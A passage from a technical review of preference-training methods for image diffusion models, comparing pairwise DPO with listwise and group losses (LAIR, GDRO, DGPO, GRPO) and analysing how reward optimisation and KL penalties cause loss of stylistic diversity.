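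How much Diffusion-DPO improves a model depends on the metric. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) tested the public Diffusion-DPO versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model from 2023. They generated five images for each of the 1,632 prompts in PartiPrompts, a common test set. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO raised the average PickScore from 22.43 to 22.69 and the average ImageReward from 0.78 to 1.07. If PickScore is treated as a Bradley–Terry score, a gap of 0.27 corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of comparisons. Both image models are now well behind the state of the art, but researchers still test extensions of Diffusion-DPO on them.

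### Rankings as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A rater picks the best image from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking an image is proportional to $e^r$. For a ranking $x_1\succ x_2\succ\dots\succ x_K$,

$$P(x_1\succ\dots\succ x_K\mid c)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(c,x_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(c,x_j)}}$$

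With two images there is one choice, and the formula is exactly Bradley–Terry.

If four images A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the chance of picking A first is $7.39/11.48$, or 64.4 per cent. The chance of then picking B from the remaining three is 66.5 per cent, and the chance of picking C over D is 73.1 per cent. The ranking A, B, C, D therefore has a probability of 0.313 and a loss of 1.16.

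The same ranking can be split into six pairs. Three have a score gap of 1 and a predicted win rate of 73.1 per cent, two have a gap of 2 and a predicted win rate of 88.1 per cent, and the pair of A and D has a gap of 3 and a predicted win rate of 95.3 per cent. If the six results were independent, their joint probability would be 0.289 and their total loss 1.24.

The numbers are close here, but splitting a ranking into pairs treats one judgement as six independent ones. Four images form six pairs, and comparing each pair independently has 64 possible outcomes. Of these, 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which a single ranking cannot produce. The other 24 are the possible rankings. If all four images have equal scores, Plackett–Luce gives each ranking a probability of 1/24, while six separate pairs give it 1/64.

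The two losses also change the scores differently. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each score up or down at the start of training, when all four scores are equal. A positive number means that training raises the score.

| Position in ranking | Six pairs | One ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| Second | +0.50 | +0.42 |
| Third | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Worst | −1.50 | −1.08 |

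The overall size of the push matters little, because developers can adjust the learning rate, but the two losses distribute it differently across the images. The pairwise loss pushes the best and worst images equally hard in opposite directions. The ranking loss pushes hardest on the worst image, which is passed over in all three choices, and only slightly on the third, which is passed over twice and then chosen in the last.

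To train an image model on rankings, one can replace each reward with the implicit reward, as in DPO. The unknown $Z(c)$ again causes no trouble. It multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction equally, so it cancels at every stage, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) spells out. Rafailov and colleagues had already worked this out for language models in an appendix to their 2023 paper. For a diffusion model, the loss at one noise level is

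$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rank}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\beta s_\theta(x_j)}-\beta s_\theta(x_k)\right)$$

This function is convex in the values of $s_\theta$, so Jensen's inequality again lets training use one random noise level at a time. With $K=2$, it is the Diffusion-DPO loss. A list of four images needs four noise predictions from each network, while processing its six pairs separately would need twelve.

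### Ranked lists from ordinary votes

In *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to image models with a method called Diffusion-LPO. They combine the user feedback for each caption into a ranked list and derive a Plackett–Luce version of DPO, which trains the model to favour each image over all those ranked below it. They report that Diffusion-LPO consistently beat pairwise DPO on visual quality and preference alignment across image generation, image editing and personalised preference tasks. Their base models included SDXL.

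Public preference data repeats prompts often enough to make such lists possible. According to Wang, Ermon and colleagues, the second version of Pick-a-Pic has roughly a million entries but only about 59,000 distinct prompts, or about 17 entries per prompt. Pairwise training treats every entry as a separate comparison.

However, a list made from pairwise votes contains no new human judgements. Suppose a user prefers A to B, then A to C, then D to A. These votes put D first and A second, and one can infer that D would also beat B and C, though the user never compared them. The votes do not determine whether B or C is better, so a complete ranking needs some other rule to order them, and Plackett–Luce then treats that order as a human judgement.

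Ranked lists that pool several users also lose the smaller group's taste, even though the longer format makes the order look more informative. In the earlier lighthouse example, a pooled ranking would put the photograph first, the watercolour second and the woodcut last, which is the larger group's order.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* treats the ranking as uncertain. Its correction uses the ranking of the same list that gives the model the highest loss. Under Plackett–Luce, this is the order from lowest to highest score. For the four images above, that order is D, C, B, A, with a loss of 7.16 instead of 1.16. The correction can make training less sensitive to a wrongly ordered list, but it cannot recover the reasons behind a disagreement.

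### Adding the size of the gap: Diffusion LAIR

A ranking records order but not distance. Wang, Ermon and colleagues use reward scores to bring the distances back. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, gives each of the $N$ images for a prompt a reward $r_i$ and converts the rewards into weights:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{r_j/\tau}},\qquad w_i=p_i-\frac1N$$

The shares $p_i$ add up to 1, so the weights add up to 0. The temperature τ controls how strongly the best image dominates. If four images have PickScores of 22.0, 21.5, 21.0 and 20.5 and τ is 0.5, their weights are +0.39, −0.01, −0.16 and −0.22. The runner-up's weight is slightly negative because its share of 0.24 is below the even share of 0.25. At τ = 0.05, the best image gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The researchers used 0.5 for SDXL and 0.05 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the smaller model learned mainly from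 the top image unless several had nearly equal scores.

The loss multiplies each weight by the corresponding implicit reward and adds a penalty on large values:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{LAIR}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,s_\theta(x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_\theta(x_i)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_\theta(x_i)$ to zero gives the target

$$s_i^*=\frac{N}{2\lambda}\,w_i$$

So each image has a finite target, and a larger λ moves all the targets closer to zero. In Diffusion-DPO, by contrast, the loss keeps falling as the gap between two images grows. The researchers also derive a bound on how far the trained model can drift from the reference model, but it assumes that limits on the listed images carry over to every image the model could generate. They describe the bound as a source of intuition, not a guarantee.

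LAIR was trained on Pick-a-Pic images grouped by prompt into lists of up to 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and up to 10 for SDXL, with every image scored by PickScore. The table compares LAIR with Diffusion-DPO and with InPO, a newer method that also trains on pairs. GenEval is an automated test of whether images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. The other scores are averages on PartiPrompts.

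| Method | PickScore, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | GenEval, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | ImageReward, SDXL | GenEval, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 21.24 | 0.17 | 42.4% | 22.43 | 0.78 | 55.1% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.50 | 0.35 | 43.3% | 22.69 | 1.07 | 57.2% |
| InPO | 21.74 | 0.72 | – | 22.72 | 1.05 | – |
| Diffusion LAIR | 21.99 | 0.81 | 51.4% | 22.77 | 1.10 | 59.2% |

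LAIR has the highest scores throughout, but its margin depends heavily on the base model. Its PickScore lead over Diffusion-DPO corresponds to winning about 62 per cent of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only about 52 per cent on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, InPO closes about four fifths of the ImageReward gap between Diffusion-DPO and LAIR without using ranked lists. On SDXL, LAIR was worse at counting objects than the base model, with a GenEval counting score of 39.7 per cent against 42.8.

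LAIR differs from Diffusion-DPO in several ways at once. Diffusion-DPO trains on the choices that users made, whereas LAIR trains on PickScore's predictions for the same kind of images, and PickScore is also one of the test metrics. The improvement on ImageReward and GenEval suggests that LAIR did more than exploit PickScore's quirks. But PickScore was trained on pairwise choices from Pick-a-Pic, and its predictions may smooth out careless votes, which could help even a method that used pairs.

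### What the list contributes

Wang, Ermon and colleagues ran an ablation that nearly separates the effect of the ranked list from the effect of the reward scores. One version of LAIR kept the full order of the images but replaced their rewards with evenly spaced values. Another kept only the identity of the top image. They also reimplemented RankDPO, an earlier method that learns from order alone. All results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PartiPrompts.

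| Information used in training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 21.243 | 0.165 |
| Order only, RankDPO | 21.642 | 0.398 |
| Order only, LAIR | 21.726 | 0.579 |
| Top image only, LAIR | 21.935 | 0.780 |
| Full scores, LAIR | 21.992 | 0.811 |

Knowing only the winner gave 92 per cent of the full improvement in PickScore, while knowing the entire order gave 64 per cent. The order-only result may partly reflect a weaker signal, because the evenly spaced values change how strongly the training weights favour the top image. Even so, the winner-only result is evidence against the idea that lists are useful because of their detailed ranking, since it used no information about the order below first place.

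A list could still help by offering more candidates from which to pick the winner. LAIR tested this on 100 prompts by limiting the length of the list. The average PickScore was 21.89 with at most two images, 21.91 with eight, 21.96 with sixteen and 21.95 with thirty. These differences are small, and there are no error bars. The regularisation strength λ had a much larger effect. Reducing it to a fifth of the chosen value lowered PickScore from 21.99 to 21.32, close to the untrained model's score. The evidence therefore suggests that the improvement comes mainly from a well-regularised loss and cleaner labels, with a modest extra gain from longer lists.

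### Matching the rewards of a group: GDRO

A method called GDRO gives stronger evidence for using more than two images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, start from the Plackett–Luce loss but replace the single winner at each stage with shares calculated from the rewards. With the images ordered from highest reward to lowest, the target at stage $i$ is

$$q_i(j)=\frac{e^{r_j/\tau}}{\sum_{m=i}^{k}e^{r_m/\tau}},\qquad j\ge i$$

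and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GDRO}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\sum_{j=i}^{k}q_i(j)\,\log\frac{e^{s_\theta(x_j)}}{\sum_{m=i}^{k}e^{s_\theta(x_m)}}$$

In this formula, $s_\theta$ already includes the factor β. Suppose the two remaining images have rewards of 0.95 and 0.93. With τ at 0.05, the researchers' setting, their targets are about 60 and 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary ranking would record a clear win for the first image. If the rewards were 0.95 and 0.60, the better image's target would be 99.9 per cent, so large gaps still have a strong effect.

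As τ approaches zero, GDRO becomes the Plackett–Luce loss, which for two images is the DPO loss. At any positive τ, the loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward between any two images equals the gap in their measured rewards divided by τ. In theory this produces the same kind of model as the KL-penalised objective, so GDRO also tends to turn small differences in reward into large differences in output.

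Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the probability of the best image also fell during training, though more slowly than that of the worst. The pairwise loss has the same weakness because it depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected images. The falling probability reduced image quality, so they added a term that trains the model to keep reconstructing the best image well.

The GDRO experiments trained FLUX.1-dev, a rectified-flow model, on GenEval and on writing specified text in an image, scored by text-recognition software (OCR). Neither reward is based on human taste. For each training prompt, 16 images were generated in advance and used in groups of six. The experiments compared GDRO with DPO and with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two versions of GRPO for image models that generate new images throughout training.

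The text-recognition score can rise while the image gets worse, so they also calculated a corrected score. They averaged ratings for prompt alignment, coherence and style from another reward model, UnifiedReward, subtracted 3, multiplied the result by the task score and added 0.2. For GenEval they left out the alignment rating because it rose along with reward hacking.

| Method | OCR score | Corrected | GPU hours | GenEval score | Corrected | GPU hours |
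|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.584 | 0.449 | – | 0.618 | 0.465 | – |
| DPO, near collapse | 0.816 | 0.534 | – | 0.649 | 0.416 | – |
| Flow-GRPO, stopped early | 0.871 | 0.548 | 60 | 0.852 | 0.476 | 250 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained longer | 0.954 | 0.481 | 149 | 0.893 | 0.464 | 340 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.872 | 0.541 | 75 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 295 |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 0.570 | 30 | 0.852 | 0.515 | 68 |

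With task scores almost equal, GDRO has the best corrected score on both tasks and took the least training time. The published corrected score for text is slightly too high (applying the formula to the published ratings gives 0.565, not 0.570), but the ranking doesn't change. GDRO also needs 16 images per prompt before training begins, or 800,000 images for GenEval, so a full comparison has to include the time needed to generate them.

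A small human study supports the claim about quality. Twenty-one people chose the best method in each of 20 sets of results from the text task. GDRO and Flow-GRPO had the same text score, 0.87, but people chose GDRO in 33.1 per cent of the judgements on alignment with the prompt and Flow-GRPO in 16.9 per cent. On general quality, they chose GDRO in 33.8 per cent, Flow-GRPO in 17.9 per cent and the original FLUX.1-dev in 33.1 per cent. So GDRO improved text without much visible damage, but people did not find its images better overall than the original model's.

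The most useful test of lists against pairs varied the group size while keeping the learning rate and β fixed. With two images per group, training became unstable and collapsed, much as DPO had. Training was stable with groups of four, six and eight, and there was no clear difference among them. Wang, Chen and colleagues reduced the number of groups per step as the groups grew, so larger groups did not simply mean more images. A plausible explanation is that each image in a larger group is compared with several others, so one odd comparison has less influence.

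GDRO also reports a run that used only the order of the images, without reward values. On the text task, this run performed better than one with τ at 0.025, which was unstable, and worse than one with τ at 0.05. The order was therefore nearly enough in GDRO, whereas in LAIR training on the order did much worse than training on only the winner. The base models, rewards and losses all differ, so the two ablations do not directly contradict each other. The results may differ because LAIR's penalty already keeps training on two images stable, while GDRO gets that stability from having more opponents.

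### A good subset against a bad one: DGPO

The method in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization*, called DGPO, reduces the whole group to a single comparison. The model generates several images for a prompt, and a reward function scores them. Each image's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Images with a positive advantage form the good subset $G^+$, and the rest form the bad subset $G^-$. The score of a subset is a weighted sum of implicit rewards,

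$$R_\theta(G)=\sum_{x\in G}\lvert A(x)\rvert\,r_\theta(c,x)$$

and the loss is the familiar Bradley–Terry loss applied to the two sums, $-\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(G^+)-R_\theta(G^-)\big)$.

If four images have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, their advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The weights in each subset add up to 1.90. The two sums are always equal because advantages average zero, and this equality removes the unknown $Z(c)$ from the comparison. DGPO then follows Diffusion-DPO and uses Jensen's inequality to turn the implicit rewards into denoising errors.

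DGPO generates new images during training, but unlike Flow-GRPO, it can use a deterministic solver. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained separately on each of three rewards.

| Reward used in training | Base model | Flow-GRPO | DGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.89 |

DGPO also trained about 20 times faster than Flow-GRPO overall, and nearly 30 times faster on GenEval. It also scored higher on aesthetics, image quality and ImageReward, none of which it used in training. But two sources of these gains have little to do with grouping. DGPO does not train on every denoising step, so each update takes less compute, and it generates its training images with a better, deterministic sampler. In the paper's ablation on text, replacing that sampler with a random one slowed DGPO down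 and lowered its final accuracy.

The comparison with Diffusion-DPO is more relevant, because neither method needs a random sampler. DGPO had clearly higher text accuracy, whether the training images came from the model being trained or from the fixed reference model. The paper attributes this to the detailed reward information within each group. That is plausible, but DGPO uses both more images per comparison and the size of their rewards, so the result does not show which of the two matters. Using images from the model being trained also had a large effect, as DGPO did notably worse when it used only images from the reference model.

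### Why a longer list cannot ask for variety

Ranking more images can improve the estimate of each image's score. Splitting four images into two pairs gives two yes-or-no answers, which carry at most 2 bits of information. Ranking all four selects one of 24 possible orders, which can carry up to 4.6 bits. It also compares every image with the other three, which makes the scores easier to place on one scale.

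But the score means the same thing as before. Under Plackett–Luce, the chance that image A ranks above image B is given by the Bradley–Terry formula, $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$, whatever other images are in the list. Adding a third image that is almost a copy of A does not change this probability, because the model has no term for similarity between images.

Variety requires such a term because the value of an image depends on what is already in the set. Suppose raters rank three pictures for the prompt "a doctor" in the order they would add them to a collection. Two are nearly identical studio portraits, and the third is a candid photograph taken in a ward. Every rater likes the portraits slightly better but wants only one of them. Half the raters therefore rank the first portrait first, the candid photograph second and the second portrait last. The other half swap the two portraits.

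Fitting Plackett–Luce to these rankings gives both portraits the same score, because they are interchangeable. If $u$ is $e^r$ for a portrait and the candid photograph's score is 0, each observed ranking has a probability of

$$\frac{u}{2u+1}\cdot\frac{1}{u+1}$$

This is largest when $u^2=\tfrac12$, which puts the candid photograph 0.35 points above each portrait. The fitted model predicts that 41 per cent of raters would choose it first, but none did. If an image model starts with equal shares of the three pictures and reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta=0.1$, it will generate the candid photograph 94 per cent of the time, even though the raters wanted one of each.

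Splitting the same rankings into pairs would give a different wrong result. Each picture beats each of the others half the time, so all three scores are equal and training leaves the shares at one third each. The two portraits together would still appear twice as often as the candid photograph. In this example, training on the longer list does more harm than training on pairs, because it turns the raters' wish for a mixture into a strong preference for a single image.

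Using continuous rewards does not solve the problem. LAIR and GDRO both weight images by their individual rewards, and neither loss has a term that compares the images with one another. DGPO prefers one subset of images to another, but it forms the subsets by sorting individual scores, so two identical portraits with high rewards can make up the good subset just as well as two different ones. Softer weights might preserve some variety by crediting several good images instead of one, but the comparisons above measure quality, preference and prompt fidelity, not how much the images for a prompt differ.

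*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an alternative called mDPO, which compares groups of samples by their collective properties, including diversity and bias. A rater could then prefer one portrait and one candid photograph to two portraits, even if they would choose either portrait over the candid photograph when comparing single images.

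## Loss of diversity when FLUX.1-dev is trained against a preference score

Reinforcement learning keeps generating new images, so it can keep raising a score long after a fixed set of comparisons would have run out. Flaws in the score can then affect the model more. The clearest case so far is from December 2025, when Chen and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1, an update of the HPS v2 reward model. The average score rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while a measure of how many painting styles the model could produce fell by three quarters. The researchers call this preference mode collapse, in which the model settles on a narrow range of images that score highly.

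### Learning from a score: DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT

DDPO, a method from 2023, treats each denoising step as a decision. The reward arrives only after the last step, and DDPO uses the standard policy-gradient formula to pass it back to all of them:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[r(c,x_0)\big]=\mathbb E\Big[r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

Each gradient on the right is the change to the network that would make one of its draws more probable. Multiplying it by the reward gives the most weight to draws that led to good images. The formula doesn't use the reward's gradient, so the reward can be any number, including the output of text-recognition software.

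ReFL, which was introduced with ImageReward, and DRaFT backpropagate the reward's gradient through the denoising network. The gradient from a single image gives detailed information about how to change the network to raise the reward, but the reward model has to be differentiable and backpropagation uses a lot of memory.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HPS v2.1 as the reward. The average score rose from 0.239 to 0.297 with DDPO, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.365 with their own version of GRPO. They describe DDPO as unstable on datasets of more than about 100 prompts. GRPO matched the gradient-based methods on the score without needing a differentiable reward, which helps explain its popularity. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes rapid growth in work on GRPO for images, video, speech and 3D since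 mid-2025. It also warns that visual models are especially prone to reward hacking.

### One GRPO update

For a group of $G$ images that the current model generates from one prompt, GRPO calculates the same normalised advantages as DGPO:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group has two images in a plain style, with rewards of 0.30 and 0.32, and two in a glossy style, with rewards of 0.35 and 0.37. The mean is 0.335 and the standard deviation is 0.027, so the advantages are −1.30, −0.56, +0.56 and +1.30. The update makes both glossy images more probable and both plain ones less probable, even if the user would be happy with any of the four.

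The advantages would have been exactly the same if the rewards had been ten times closer together, at 0.330, 0.332, 0.335 and 0.337. Dividing by the standard deviation makes training independent of the reward's scale, but it also means that a trivial difference in reward affects training as much as a large one. Pairwise rewards in GRPO are meant to fix this weakness.

GRPO then returns to the denoising steps that produced each image. For every step it calculates a ratio $\rho$, the probability of that step under the network in training divided by its probability under the network that generated the images. The objective is

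$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t^i\Big]$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range.

For the best image, which has an advantage of 1.30, every ratio starts at 1. Raising a ratio increases the objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one round can usefully raise the probability of a step by up to 10 per cent. For the worst image, the limit is a 10 per cent fall.

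Clipping limits the change in each round but not the total drift from the original model, which only the KL term penalizes. Each round generates new images and starts again with ratios of 1, so ten rounds at the limit would multiply a step's probability by 2.6.

Every step in generating an image also gets the same advantage, so if a well-composed image goes wrong in its last few steps, the update makes its good early steps less probable too.

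### Adding randomness to a rectified-flow model

The ratio $\rho$ requires random steps, which rectified-flow models normally lack. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add randomness in a way that leaves the distribution of images at every noise level unchanged. Let $v_\theta$ be the predicted velocity, $\delta$ the length of a step and $g_t$ the strength of the added noise. One step towards the clean image is then

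$$z_{t-\delta}=z_t-\delta\Big[v_\theta+\frac{g_t^2}{2t}\big(z_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]+g_t\sqrt{\delta}\,\epsilon$$

With $g_t=0$, this is the ordinary deterministic step. Substituting the definitions of $z_t$ and the velocity shows that $z_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the image. So when $g_t>0$, each step removes slightly more noise than usual and then adds some fresh noise.

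This also makes the KL term easy to compute. Each step is a Gaussian draw with the same variance under both models, so the divergence depends only on how far apart their predicted velocities are:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\delta}{2}\Big(\frac{g_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{g_t}\Big)^2\big\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\big\|^2$$

Liu and colleagues found that they could train on rough images generated in 10 steps, and return to the usual 40 steps after training. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Adding too little noise slowed learning because the images in a group hardly differed, while adding too much ruined the images.

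DanceGRPO uses the same kind of random steps but differs in two ways that could affect variety. It omits the KL penalty by default, because Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance without it. It also starts all images in a group from the same noise, because separate starting noises had led to unstable training and reward hacking in video. The images in a group then differ only through the noise added along the way, which probably makes their compositions more alike and narrows the range of images compared by reward.

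### Why even perfect training can lose a style

Some loss of variety follows from the objective and would occur with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Suppose the reference model draws a prompt in the plain and the glossy style equally often, and that every plain image has a reward of 0.31 and every glossy one 0.36. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each share by $e^{r/\beta}$. With β at 0.01, the odds in favour of the glossy style become

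$$e^{(0.36-0.31)/0.01}=e^{5}\approx148$$

The share of glossy images rises from 50 to 99.3 per cent, so a user who asks for four images will get only glossy ones 97 per cent of the time. If the two styles are treated as completely dissimilar, the Vendi score falls from 2 to 1.04.

With β at 0.1, the glossy share would be only 62 per cent, while at 0.001 the plain style would appear about once in $5\times10^{21}$ images. The outcome depends on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so a β of 0.01 cannot be called strong or weak without knowing the reward gap.

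GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, when the KL penalty is weak, modest differences in reward concentrate the target distribution, $p^*$, on one kind of output. A better training algorithm then only reproduces that concentration more faithfully. Outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β, as in the earlier example of the doctors.

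*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that the optimum gives every option a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but it rules out only complete collapse. Plain images would still have a nonzero probability if they were one in 150, but most users would never see one.

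The concentration on glossy images could be justified only if the score reflected what people want for each prompt. If it did, and people preferred glossy images by a wide margin, a model that drew mostly glossy images would satisfy most requests. But Chen and colleagues show a case where HPS v2.1 gave a high score to an oily, heavily rendered image even though the prompt asked for minimalism. If an image that follows the prompt scores 0.31 and a glossy one scores 0.36, the same arithmetic removes the style that the user requested.

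### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Finite sampling can reduce diversity further. If a style has fallen to 5 per cent of a model's outputs, a group of 16 images will contain none of it 44 per cent of the time. If it has fallen to 1 per cent, this happens 85 per cent of the time. A group without the rare style provides no comparison between it and the common one.

Sampling can remove a style even when its average reward is as high as that of the alternative. The optimum would keep the two in balance, but individual images vary in reward, and one unusually high-scoring glossy image in a small group shifts the model slightly towards gloss. The next group may reverse the shift or add to it. If repeated shifts towards gloss make the plain style rare, it appears in few later groups, and the model gets few chances to recover it.

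Larger groups and smaller updates reduce this kind of loss, but they do not change the 99 per cent calculated above. Training the same model with increasing group sizes would help to distinguish loss caused by sampling, which should shrink as the groups grow, from loss caused by the objective, which should settle near the calculated share.

GRPO's normalisation can also push a model past the optimum of the original objective. At that optimum, the reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the new odds, here $0.01\times\ln148=0.05$. GRPO divides the gap by the group's standard deviation. In a large group split evenly between the two styles, the standard deviation is 0.025 and the normalised gap is 2. When 99 per cent of the images are glossy, the standard deviation falls to 0.005 and the normalised gap rises to 10, while the opposing penalty is still about 0.05. The update therefore pushes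 harder against each plain image as the plain style becomes rarer. In real groups, rewards also vary within each style, so the standard deviation shrinks less and the effect is weaker, but in the same direction.

Without a penalty, as in DanceGRPO's default setting, nothing in the objective stops this process. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to maximising average reward. In its idealised account of training, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to their difference in reward, so a small advantage compounds until one outcome has nearly all the probability. How much variety a model keeps then depends largely on when its developers stop training.

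*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an idealised case with exact gradients, free of sampling noise, and a separate parameter for each answer. Even in this case, the probability of the best answers can fall exponentially during training. The KL penalty must be weak for the model to improve much, but a weak penalty begins to counteract the fall only after most of the damage has occurred.

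### What happened to FLUX.1-dev

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300 steps each, using prompts from the HPS v2 dataset. They then tested the resulting models on DivGenBench, their benchmark of 3,200 prompts, which has a separate measure for each of its four subjects.

For identity, the prompts combine three age groups, six ethnicities, two genders and 40 facial features. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the measure is the average similarity between all pairs of faces, so a lower number means more variety. For style, the prompts name 27 historical painting styles. The measure matches each generated image to the real painting closest in style and counts the different paintings matched. It then estimates what this count would be for an unlimited number of images and divides that estimate by the corresponding figure for a held-out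 set of real paintings.

Each layout prompt specifies two to five objects of one kind. A detector draws a box around each object, and the layout measure is one minus the average overlap between the boxes in images from the same prompt. For tone, 18 keywords specify brightness, contrast or saturation. The tone measure is the sum of the standard deviations of these three properties over all the images.

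| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPS v2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Photographic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS v2.1 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS v2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.581 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
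| Flow-GRPO, HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

With HPS v2.1 as the only reward, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both made the images less varied on all four measures. GenEval scores, which measure whether the model draws the right objects in the right numbers and places, also fell. Flow-GRPO reached a slightly higher HPS score than DanceGRPO but lost far more style coverage.

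Little of the gain in HPS carried over to other measures. After Flow-GRPO training, the average score from an aesthetic predictor fell from 6.417 to 5.888, CLIP's measure of agreement with the prompt fell from 0.315 to 0.283, and PickScore barely changed. ImageReward rose slightly, from 1.670 to 1.703. Overall, this looks more like reward hacking than a trade of diversity for aesthetic quality.

Twenty human evaluators also noticed the difference. They looked at 80 sets of images, 20 for each subject, and chose the model that best produced the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7 per cent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 per cent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent.

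Most of these results measure how well the model follows varied prompts. Only the layout measure compares images from the same prompt, so it alone shows how much those images differ.

The measures also do not check each image against its prompt. A model that varied brightness at random and ignored the keywords would have high photographic variance. Inconsistent counting can also raise the layout score, since two objects in one image can never fully overlap with four in another. The GenEval results are therefore a useful complement.

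The developers of the two methods also reported evidence of collapse. Xue and colleagues found that training on HPS v2.1 alone gave images an unnatural, "oily" look and lowered FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without a KL penalty, different starting noises for the same prompt produced almost identical pictures in a single style. Most of DivGenBench would not detect this loss of variety.

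### Using a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues report that a KL penalty prevented this collapse. PickScore reached 23.31 with the penalty and 23.41 without it, so the penalty reduced the gain over the untrained model by about 6 per cent. They chose the penalty's weight, β, to keep the divergence from the reference model small and nearly constant throughout training.

The penalty also protected image quality when the reward did not measure preference. Training on GenEval reached a score of 0.95 with or without the penalty, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. Reaching that GenEval score therefore did not require a large loss of quality. However, training took longer with the penalty, and some prompts still showed reward hacking.

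The evidence on diversity is weaker than the evidence on quality, because Liu and colleagues showed the effect with sample images and did not measure diversity numerically. The results on FLUX.1-dev are also inconclusive. Chen and colleagues took their Flow-GRPO settings from a stable configuration for PickScore, but they do not state whether the KL penalty was active. Flow-GRPO may have collapsed in their study because the penalty failed, because its strength did not suit the new reward or model, or because it was switched off.

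A stronger penalty would keep the model closer to the original FLUX.1-dev. In the two-style example, doubling β to 0.02 lowers the glossy share from 99.3 to 92.4 per cent. To keep it below 75 per cent, β would have to be at least 0.046, and a penalty that strong would also hold back changes that users want. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this problem in language models, where a very strong penalty suppressed both harmful changes and useful exploration.

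### Choosing a different divergence

The usual penalty, often called the reverse KL, averages over images from the trained model. A style the model no longer produces drops out of that average, so the penalty for losing it is limited. In the two-style example, removing the plain style entirely incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln2$, or 0.007 at β = 0.01, while the average reward rises by 0.025.

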